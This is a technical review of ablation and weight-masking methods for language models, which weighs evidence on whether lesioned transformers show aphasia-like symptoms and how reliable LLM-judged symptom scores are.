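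Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the harm from ablation into two effects. Deletion removes the information that the ablated part carried about the input. Spoofing inserts false or contradictory information, so the model treats the input as a different one or enters an incoherent state. To measure how important a part's information is, a researcher should minimize spoofing.

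Let $a(x)$ be the part's output for input $x$, and let $g(c)$ be the average loss when the constant $c$ replaces that output. The loss here measures how far the ablated model's predictions depart from the intact model's. Four common methods differ only in the replacement:

| Method | Value that replaces $a(x)$ | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablation | 0 | $g(0)$ |
| Mean ablation | The part's average output, $\bar a$ | $g(\bar a)$ |
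| Resampled ablation | The part's output for a random other input, $a(X')$ | $E[g(a(X'))]$ |
| Optimal ablation | The constant $c^*$ that minimises the loss | $g(c^*) = \min_c g(c)$ |

None of these replacements carries information about the current input. Optimal ablation never gives a higher loss than the others, because the minimum of $g$ cannot exceed any single value of $g$ or any average of its values. Li and Janson conclude that any extra loss under the other methods comes entirely from spoofing. They find the constant that minimizes $g$ by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean.

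The methods were tested on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median attention head or feed-forward block, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero-ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resampled ablation. By this measure, about nine tenths of the harm from zeroing a typical head or block did not come from losing its information.

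Li and Janson also compared the methods with counterfactual ablation, which replaces a part's output with its output on a nearly identical sentence with different names. This replacement fits the rest of the sentence better, but researchers have to design suitable sentence pairs for each task. Optimal ablation's ranking of the parts was the closest to counterfactual ablation's, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero-ablation.

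The optimal constant can retain information common to all the test sentences, for example that the next word should be a name. A part that supplies this information would then look unimportant on that task, but could look more important on a varied set of texts. Mean ablation has the same limitation, since it also averages over the chosen texts.

### Replacement values for masked weights

These methods replace a part's output, while a Bernoulli mask replaces weights. Roll and colleagues argue that zero is not critical to their design because replacing deleted weights with averages gave similar results. The table gives their Gemma 3 results for each replacement, compared with zeroing under the same mask:

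| Replacement | Size relative to the deleted weights | Typical change in KL divergence | Distance between text features | Agreement on the Key–feed-forward difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the matrix | 0.2% | Factor of 1.02 | 1.37 | 0.81 |
| Mean of each row | 2.5% | Factor of 1.17 | 2.46 | 0.38 |
| Mean of each column | 4.9% | Factor of 1.55 | 2.70 | 0.40 |

The last column is a cosine, which would be 1 if Key and feed-forward lesions differed in exactly the same way under both replacements. The matrix mean agrees fairly well with zeroing, but the row and column means agree only weakly, so this control gives limited support to the claim that the findings do not depend on using zero as the replacement value.

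Even using the matrix mean instead of zero changed the text considerably. The distance between the two conditions was 1.37, larger than the 1.16 between Key and feed-forward lesions in the same features. This comparison is rough because averaging over lesions may have reduced the second figure more than the first.

Under a full mask, replacement with row means sets every weight in row $i$ to the row's mean $r_i$, so the output entry is $y_i = r_i \sum_j x_j$. The output therefore lies along the same line for every input. When the matrix is Down, Gemma's output norm enlarges this vector, so every token receives a large and almost uninformative update instead of none. Using row means is therefore a different ablation from zeroing, and arguably a less natural one.

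The control also does not address the main point of the objection, which is that zeroing weights produces unusual activations. Zero is an ordinary value for a weight, since the average weight of a trained matrix is close to zero. Replacing weights with that average instead of zero therefore does little to change the activations.

A more direct test would keep the average contribution of each deleted weight. If $\mu_j$ is the average of input $x_j$ over a set of reference texts, the masked output becomes

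$$\tilde y = \sum_j M_j w_j x_j + \sum_j (1-M_j)\,w_j \mu_j = y - \sum_j (1-M_j)\,w_j\,(x_j-\mu_j)$$

The mask then removes only the variation around the average. This requires adding a constant to each output entry after drawing the mask. For example, if an input averages 10 and its weight is 0.5, plain deletion subtracts about 5 from the output. With the constant added, deletion lowers the output by only 0.5 when the input is 11.

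The objection that zeroing puts a model in unusual states also applies to partial masks. They leave some weights in place, but they add noise that the model does not normally encounter. Light masks keep the model closer to its usual states than zeroing does, but heavy masks may not.

### Self-repair

Unnatural values can make a part look more important than it is, but self-repair can make it look less important. In self-repair, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect, later layers compensate for the removed part. If a part adds 2.0 to the score of the right token, and later layers add 1.2 more than before when it is removed, the score falls by only 0.8.

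Li and Janson list the study by McGrath and colleagues among those that used resampled outputs, so this compensation is not simply a reaction to zeros.

A researcher can measure the compensation by running the lesioned model twice, once with the later layers computing their updates as usual and once with those updates replaced by the ones from the intact model. The difference between the two scores is the effect of the later layers' response. This works for both a zeroed part and a fixed Bernoulli mask.

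The search over attention heads shows that single removals can reveal little. In Llama-2-13B-chat, zeroing any one of 1,305 of the 1,600 heads left the Cinderella story unchanged, word for word, but zeroing 101 heads together reduced it to fragments. Self-repair could explain part of this contrast, but so could many small effects that don't change the text produced by greedy decoding until they add up.

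A Bernoulli mask on one matrix has the same weakness as zeroing that matrix, because the later layers stay intact and can compensate. This might partly explain why Qwen 2.5 7B showed symptoms only after lesions to several layers. Roll and colleagues found minimal effects even when they ablated pairs of components in that model. Errors accumulating across layers would also fit this pattern.

Random masks over larger parts are better suited to finding backups, because each mask tests many combinations at once. Llama 3.2 1B has 512 attention heads, which form 130,816 pairs, so zeroing every pair separately would take 130,816 lesions. A mask that deletes each head with probability 0.05 removes both heads of about 327 pairs on average. Because many other heads are missing at the same time, identifying the responsible pair takes many masks and a model of the interactions.

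### Choosing a method

The choice depends on whether the question concerns a particular part, tolerance to damage, or the existence of a lesion with a certain effect. The costs below are for one model and one set of prompts:

| Method | What it controls | Main cost | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing a chosen part | Exactly which part is missing | One lesion per part | Whether behaviour changes without that part, including any self-repair |
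| Partial Bernoulli mask on a matrix | The share of weights deleted | Often dozens of draws per comparison | How well the matrix tolerates scattered loss |
| Random masks over heads or layers | How often each part is missing | Hundreds or thousands of draws | Each part's average effect when others are missing too |
| Equal number of random deletions | The number of weights or units deleted | A few extra draws per lesion | Whether placement or selection matters beyond the count |
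| Guided search | The type of output that the lesion should produce | Up to thousands of answers per lesion | That some lesion produces this output |
| Multiplicative noise | The share of units and the noise level | Many draws at each setting | Effects of graded damage that leaves average weights unchanged |
| Mean or resampled replacement | The value that takes the part's place | Runs on reference texts | The effect of losing the part's information with less disruption than zero usually causes |
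| Optimal replacement | The constant that does the least harm | An optimisation for each part | The smallest loss possible without the part's information about the input |

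## What masking studies have found about language models

Roll and colleagues tested whether damage to different parts of a transformer causes different kinds of failure. They found a small, repeatable difference between attention and feed-forward lesions, and the results also depended on the lesion's depth. Researchers disagree about whether such failures resemble human aphasia, partly because they have chosen and scored lesions in very different ways.

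### Attention against feed-forward lesions

For each model, layer and nonzero mask rate, Roll and colleagues averaged the symptom profiles of the four attention lesions and of the three feed-forward lesions, then subtracted one average from the other. With 90 layers and four rates, this gave 360 matched comparisons. The average of the 360 differences had a length of 3.73 percentage points (95% interval 2.45 to 5.66). For full masks alone, the average of the 90 differences had a length of 8.05 points (4.45 to 14.46).

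Noise alone would produce a distance above zero, because a distance cannot be negative. Roll and colleagues accounted for this with a sign-flip test, which repeatedly reverses the direction of randomly chosen comparisons and counts how often the average difference is at least as long as the real one. The p-values were 0.0004 for the full set of 360 comparisons and 0.018 for the 90 with full masks. The full-mask distance is larger but less certain, because averaging fewer comparisons leaves more noise.

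More than half of the squared distance comes from a single symptom:

| Symptom | Feed-forward minus attention (points) | 95% interval | Share of the squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning unclear | 2.72 | 1.55 to 3.95 | 53% |
| Off-topic | 1.36 | 0.10 to 2.69 | 13% |
| Stock phrases | 1.05 | 0.07 to 2.06 | 8% |
| False starts | 0.98 | 0.53 to 1.45 | 7% |

Only the differences in unclear meaning and false starts remain significant after correcting for the 21 symptoms tested. Roll and colleagues list the eight largest differences, and all eight symptoms are more common after feed-forward lesions. These differences make up 97% of the squared distance, so no symptom can be more than about 0.7 points more common after attention lesions. This fits poorly with their statement that attention damage disproportionately impairs phonology and fluency, especially since false starts are a fluency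 symptom. A more modest description is that feed-forward lesions make the text unclear somewhat more often than attention lesions do.

The difference remains after several changes to the analysis. It is 3.21 points after removing differences in the total number of symptoms, and 3.20 after leaving out repetition, stock phrases and off-topic answers. It appears in both the connected-text prompts (4.12) and the others (3.84). Adjusting for the length and variety of the answers reduces it to 2.52 points, and adjusting for repeated words as well reduces it to 2.10 (p = 0.044), so some of the difference in symptoms reflects how short or repetitive the text is.

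Of the 35 ways to split the seven components into groups of three and four, separating the feed-forward matrices (Gate, Up and Down) from the rest gives the largest distance. The second-largest, 3.27 points, comes from grouping Output with the feed-forward matrices. Output may therefore behave partly like them under partial masks, though it has to match Value under full masks.

### Five models and three families

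The difference points in broadly the same direction in all five models. When Roll and colleagues treated each model as a single observation, the p-value was 0.091, and with each of the three families as an observation it was 0.333. These look like weak results, but no data could have produced smaller ones. Five models allow only $2^5 = 32$ patterns of signs, and the real pattern and its mirror image always give the same distance. With the common convention of adding one to both counts, the smallest possible p-values are

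$$\frac{2+1}{2^5+1} = 0.091, \qquad \frac{2+1}{2^3+1} = 0.333$$

The tests returned exactly these values. A sixth model with a difference in the same direction could have lowered the first value to 0.046. For now, the results support a difference in these five models. They are encouraging but inconclusive about transformers in general.

Roll and colleagues also report that the raw symptom profiles of different families are nearly parallel, with average cosines of 0.936 for attention lesions and 0.944 for feed-forward lesions. This is weaker evidence of a shared response to damage, because repetition and off-topic answers dominate the lesioned models' symptoms, and any two profiles dominated by the same symptoms will have a high cosine whatever the lesions did.

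Feed-forward lesions produced only 7% more symptoms per answer than attention lesions (1.445 against 1.350), while instruction tuning reduced the number of symptoms by 81%. The contrast between the two lesion types holds for averages over hundreds of lesions, but nobody could use it to tell what a single lesion had damaged. The classifier that barely beat guessing on an unseen model (0.553) did no better on an unseen model family (0.550).

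The decoding method also affects the results. Roll and colleagues repeated some Gemma lesions with random sampling and a penalty on repeated words. The Gate and Up profiles stayed fairly similar to those from greedy decoding, with cosines of 0.68 and 0.67, but the Key profile had a cosine of only 0.07. The seemingly typical effect of a Key lesion may therefore be mostly specific to greedy decoding.

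### Symptoms by depth

At mask rates of 0.75 and 1, lesions to the earliest layers were the most likely to make a model leave out function words and word endings or shorten its sentences. Several semantic symptoms, including unclear meaning and invented words, came mostly from lesions to the first half of the network. Fluency symptoms, such as false starts, and phonological symptoms, such as substituted sounds, were most common when the lesions were about 60% of the way through the network.

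Roll and colleagues found this order surprising because meaning and grammar are usually considered higher-level than the sounds of words. They speculate that a transformer processes meaning and grammar early, which leaves the later layers, closer to the output, to handle the form of the text.

One masking study correlated symptoms' curves across layers to test whether related symptoms share a depth pattern. The average correlation was 0.521 within a category and 0.226 between categories (p = 0.0004). But fluency symptoms correlated with each other at only 0.295, hardly more than unrelated symptoms, so they share little of a common depth pattern.

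The phonological peak is based on few observations. Roll and colleagues rescaled each symptom's curve to run from 0 to 1, so rare and common symptoms look equally prominent. Phonological symptoms appear in about 0.2% of lesioned answers. At that rate, each would occur about 45 times in the roughly 22,000 distinct answers at the two highest mask rates, spread over all the layers of five models.

Depth may also be confounded with the amount of damage. The same mask might make whole sentences incoherent in an early layer but cause only a minor error in a later one. Comparing early and late masks that change the next-token probabilities equally would help separate the effect of depth from the effect of the amount of damage.

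The picture-naming study found a different order of errors, with invented words appearing late rather than early. When Yang and colleagues altered half the units in one of LLaVA's 40 layers, the model mostly gave no answer if the damage was in the lowest layers. Words related in meaning to the correct one came mainly from layers 17 to 29, and invented words from about layer 28 upwards at high noise levels. Yang and colleagues call the two studies' depth effects analogous but acknowledge that the errors at each depth differ. Both studies found early layers more vulnerable, which could be true even if layers do not specialise in meaning or sound.

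### How far to trust the symptom scores

All these symptom rates depend on how Gemini 2.5 Flash scores the answers. *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)* (2025) explains that ordinary clinical tests are unsuitable because they use several modalities and their scoring assumes patterns of impairment that have no counterpart in a text-only model. Speech-language pathologists therefore helped adapt the Quick Aphasia Battery to text. Experts scored 561 texts, 306 from people and 255 from language models, to check Gemini's scoring.

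Simple percentages of agreement are misleading for rare symptoms, since two scorers who almost always answer "absent" will almost always agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the six symptoms that Roll and colleagues highlight as more common after feed-forward lesions, Gemini's kappa with the experts ranged from 0.115 to 0.467.

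The second scorer, Gemma 4 E2B, checked 300 answers for ten symptoms each. It agreed with Gemini on 93.6% of the 3,000 judgements, with a kappa of 0.455, which implies that about 88% agreement would be expected by chance. The scorers disagreed on 192 judgements. If they marked symptoms as present equally often, each did so about 188 times, and both marked the same symptom in about 92 cases. On that assumption, when at least one scorer marked a symptom, both did only about a third of the time.

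A more serious problem is that Gemini's and Gemma's scores conflict on how Key lesions differ from feed-forward lesions. The profiles for the two lesion types were 9.16 points apart when Gemini scored the answers and 9.86 when Gemma scored the same answers. However, the cosine between the two differences was −0.38, meaning they pointed in partly opposite directions, so the second distance does not confirm the first. This check covered only 18 groups of lesions, and noise may account for much of both distances.

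A third scorer, from Alibaba's Qwen family, scored 500 answers, and its agreement with Gemini was close to chance (kappa 0.026). Qwen may be a poor judge of these symptoms. Expert scores for the same 500 answers would show which model was less accurate. Gemini and Gemma agreed more closely, but they are not fully independent scorers because Google developed both.

Random scoring errors would normally make a difference between lesions harder to detect. Systematic errors could create a false difference if Gemini misread some kind of text that one group of lesions produces more often, such as strings of punctuation. Removing degenerate text left the distance at 3.81 points, which counts against that explanation. Ten text features that a program computed without any scorer also differed between attention and feed-forward lesions, by 0.295 standard deviations in total. The evidence that the two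 groups of lesions differ is therefore stronger than the evidence that they differ in the particular symptoms named.

The strictest filter supports the same conclusion. It kept only the 11 symptoms with the best agreement on a statistic designed for rare categories, and it cut the distance to 1.54 points (p = 0.052). The filter must have excluded the symptom "unclear meaning", because that symptom alone would give a distance of 2.72.

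### What undamaged models do

Symptoms in a lesioned model are evidence of damage only if the intact model lacks them. In connected text, lesions hardly change the average rates, which were already far from those of people telling stories. The last two columns give differences in percentage points:

| Symptom category | Rate in people | Intact models minus people | Lesioned minus intact models |
|---|---|---|---|
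| Semantic | 18.3% | −13.9 | −0.1 |
| Syntactic | 17.7% | −16.6 | +0.2 |
| Fluency | 15.0% | −15.0 | +1.3 |
| Phonological | 4.6% | −4.6 | +0.1 |
| Repetition, stock phrases, off-topic answers | 14.2% | +18.1 | +1.1 |

The symptom rates for intact models are less precise than they look. Roll and colleagues base them on 7,980 outputs, but five models answering five prompts with greedy decoding can give only 25 different answers, apart from tiny numerical differences between runs. Their 0.0% rate for fluency and phonological symptoms therefore means only that none appeared in about 25 different answers.

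This baseline does not affect the contrast between attention and feed-forward lesions. Each comparison uses the same model and layer, so subtracting the intact rates from both sides would leave the difference unchanged. The baseline matters more for the comparison with people. When Roll and colleagues compared the average lesioned model with human speech, most of the gap already existed before they deleted any weights.

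A different decoding rule gives a much cleaner baseline. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* penalised repeated words because some intact base models fell into loops without the penalty. Using the same battery's list of 19 features and another AI judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it found a median of 0.0 features per connected-text answer in intact models and 2.7 after lesions to attention heads. Its intact Pythia-1B, about as large as the models that Roll and colleagues damaged, averaged 0.4. Its lesions also removed heads from many layers at once, so the two experiments differ in the damage as well as the baseline.

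### The case against a resemblance to aphasia

Roll and colleagues used the same checklist to score 6,000 responses from AphasiaBank, 1,000 from each of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from healthy controls. Unclear meaning appeared in 45.2% of the human responses and 14.4% of the lesioned models' answers. For anomia, or failure to find a word, the rates were 22.2% and 0.3%. Repetition loops were more common in the models' answers, at 43.4% compared with 10.9% in the human responses.

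A syndrome is a cluster of symptoms, so the argument also concerns which symptoms occur together. Experts scored 561 texts, 306 from people and 255 from language models. In the human texts, 33 pairs of symptoms had a correlation above 0.2, compared with three pairs in the model texts. Under a rule based on the classical syndromes, 50 of the human texts matched a syndrome and none of the model texts did. Low symptom rates in the models probably explain some of this difference, because rare symptoms have few chances to occur together.

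However, the overall patterns of co-occurrence in people and models were somewhat related. Across all pairs of symptoms, the human correlations and the model correlations correlated at 0.373. Excluding answers that contained loops raised this to 0.662, but with random sampling and a repetition penalty it was 0.035, no better than chance. Because removing loops afterward raised the correlation and preventing them during generation lowered it, it is hard to say how much structure people and models share.

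Roll and colleagues also compared the lesioned components with particular types of aphasia, by subtracting the average from each profile and calculating cosines between human groups and components. Anomic aphasia, in which people speak fluently but struggle to find words, was closest to Key lesions, with a cosine of 0.81. Broca's aphasia was closest to Gate lesions (0.67) and Wernicke's to Up lesions (0.59). Only the match between anomic aphasia and Key remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

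Even that match is weak evidence about aphasia, because healthy controls also had their highest cosine similarity with Key lesions. Their score of 0.70 was higher than the best match for Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. The Key profile is also the one that changed almost completely under a different decoding rule.

### The case for a resemblance

Three other studies report matches between damaged models and people with aphasia. They differ from the masking experiment in nearly every choice that could affect the answer:

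| Study | Damage | Choice of lesion | Comparison with patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll and colleagues | Bernoulli masks on one matrix | Every layer, component and mask rate, mostly averaged | Rates and co-occurrence of symptoms in written answers |
| *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* | Overwritten experts or neurons | Highest scores after fine-tuning on patients' speech | Total score on a clinical test, and sample answers |
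| Yang and colleagues | Noise in one layer | Best setting and seed for each patient | Counts of seven response types in picture naming |
| *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* | Zeroed attention heads | Search guided by a classifier | The type assigned to the model's answer |

The evidence for distinct aphasia subtypes is weakest in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*. Its main measure, the Aphasia Quotient, combines scores for speech, comprehension, repetition and naming, so it measures severity rather than type. In the dense model, lesions meant to produce Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia led to similar scores. Reporting the four scores separately would have been more informative, since people with Broca's aphasia usually understand speech much better than people with Wernicke's.

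The researchers also trained a classifier to tell the two types apart, and it assigned 80% to 95% of the models' outputs to the intended type. But they applied it to models fine-tuned on patients' transcripts, before any lesion, and it had no category for healthy speech or machine failure. The published evidence of subtypes in the lesioned models is mainly their answers to one question, "How are you today?" Roll and colleagues respond that matching a model to a broad category can hide large differences in the number, mixture and co-occurrence of symptoms.

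The head-lesion study independently supports that warning. It reran an earlier method, published by Chengcheng Wang and colleagues in 2025, that compares a model's text with patients' speech using text-similarity measures. By that method's standard, 15 of 48 groups of lesions produced the intended type of aphasia. Of the 47 answers long enough to score, the new classifier, which can also identify machine failure, labelled 35 as machine failures and none as Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia.

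Their own search did better, reaching its target in 54 of 66 settings across 11 models. It found some type of aphasia in every model on both tasks, with Broca's in 15 of the 22 model-task pairs and Wernicke's in 17. The classifier is weak on Wernicke's aphasia, though. It recognised 46% of held-out Wernicke transcripts, and 38% of those without an identical copy elsewhere in the data. It also tends to label short answers as Broca's. For example, it gave the reply "You have to ask for it!" from one model a 67% probability of Broca's aphasia, although the sentence is complete and grammatical.

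*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* also reports that the Broca and Wernicke lesions overlap heavily. For the same model and task, a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion were also in the larger one. When removing a head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made the answer more Wernicke-like too. This is hard to reconcile with separate modules for grammar and meaning, and the researchers do not claim that such modules exist. They agree with Roll and colleagues' call for caution and use the types of aphasia only as labels for different failures.

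### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict comes from how the studies select lesions. Roll and colleagues average over lesions, including many that do almost nothing, to find what damage typically looks like. The other studies search for lesions that resemble a particular patient or type of aphasia. Both results can be true, because the average can differ greatly from human aphasia even if a few lesions come close. Yang and colleagues matched far fewer patients with the median seed than with the best one, and the classifier-guided lesions rarely produced their intended type of aphasia on new prompts.

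The task also matters, because each answer in picture naming is a single word and a profile has only seven numbers. A model can match a profile without being able to repeat a sentence, follow a question or tell a story. Yang and colleagues tested how much of the matching came from realistic combinations of errors. For 34.9% of patients, at least one of five randomly drawn lesion settings matched the patient's profile in six or more categories. When they drew the count for each category independently, which removes the relation between categories, the figure was still 25.8%. At a threshold of five or more categories, the model's actual profiles did no better than the independently drawn ones (62.7% against 63.4%).

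Yang and colleagues list four differences from earlier work, including that of Roll and colleagues: they used pictures, matched individual patients instead of broad types, applied graded damage instead of zeroing, and claimed only that the outputs correspond. The points about pictures and the limited claim are fair. The contrast with broad types applies more to the studies of Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia than to Roll and colleagues, who scored 21 separate symptoms. The contrast with zeroing overlooks the partial masks, which also grade the damage. Using noise may still matter, since it produced more matches than deletion in Yang and colleagues' comparison, though their search included more settings for noise.

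An undamaged model can also imitate aphasic speech. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, researchers subtracted a model's average internal state on healthy transcripts from its average on patients' transcripts, then added the difference to an intact model while it wrote. At least one of two experts recognised the intended type of aphasia in 58% of the answers, for both Broca's and Wernicke's. By the classifier's count, the type carried over to 67 of 153 answers to new prompts, compared with 1 of 139 for lesions in the same models. Output that resembles aphasic speech is therefore weak evidence that a model's parts are organised like a brain's.

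The two sides largely agree that lesioned models make fewer errors of sound than patients do. Yang and colleagues found that LLaVA rarely replaced a word with a real word that sounds similar, such as "pair" for "pear". These errors averaged at most about 3.5% of its responses across layers, compared with about 12% of the patients' responses and 38% among patients in whom they were the main error. Roll and colleagues likewise found phonological symptoms in 4.4% of human responses and 0.2% of lesioned models' answers. Yang and colleagues attribute the shortage to the way a language model retrieves words, which it does not index by sound.
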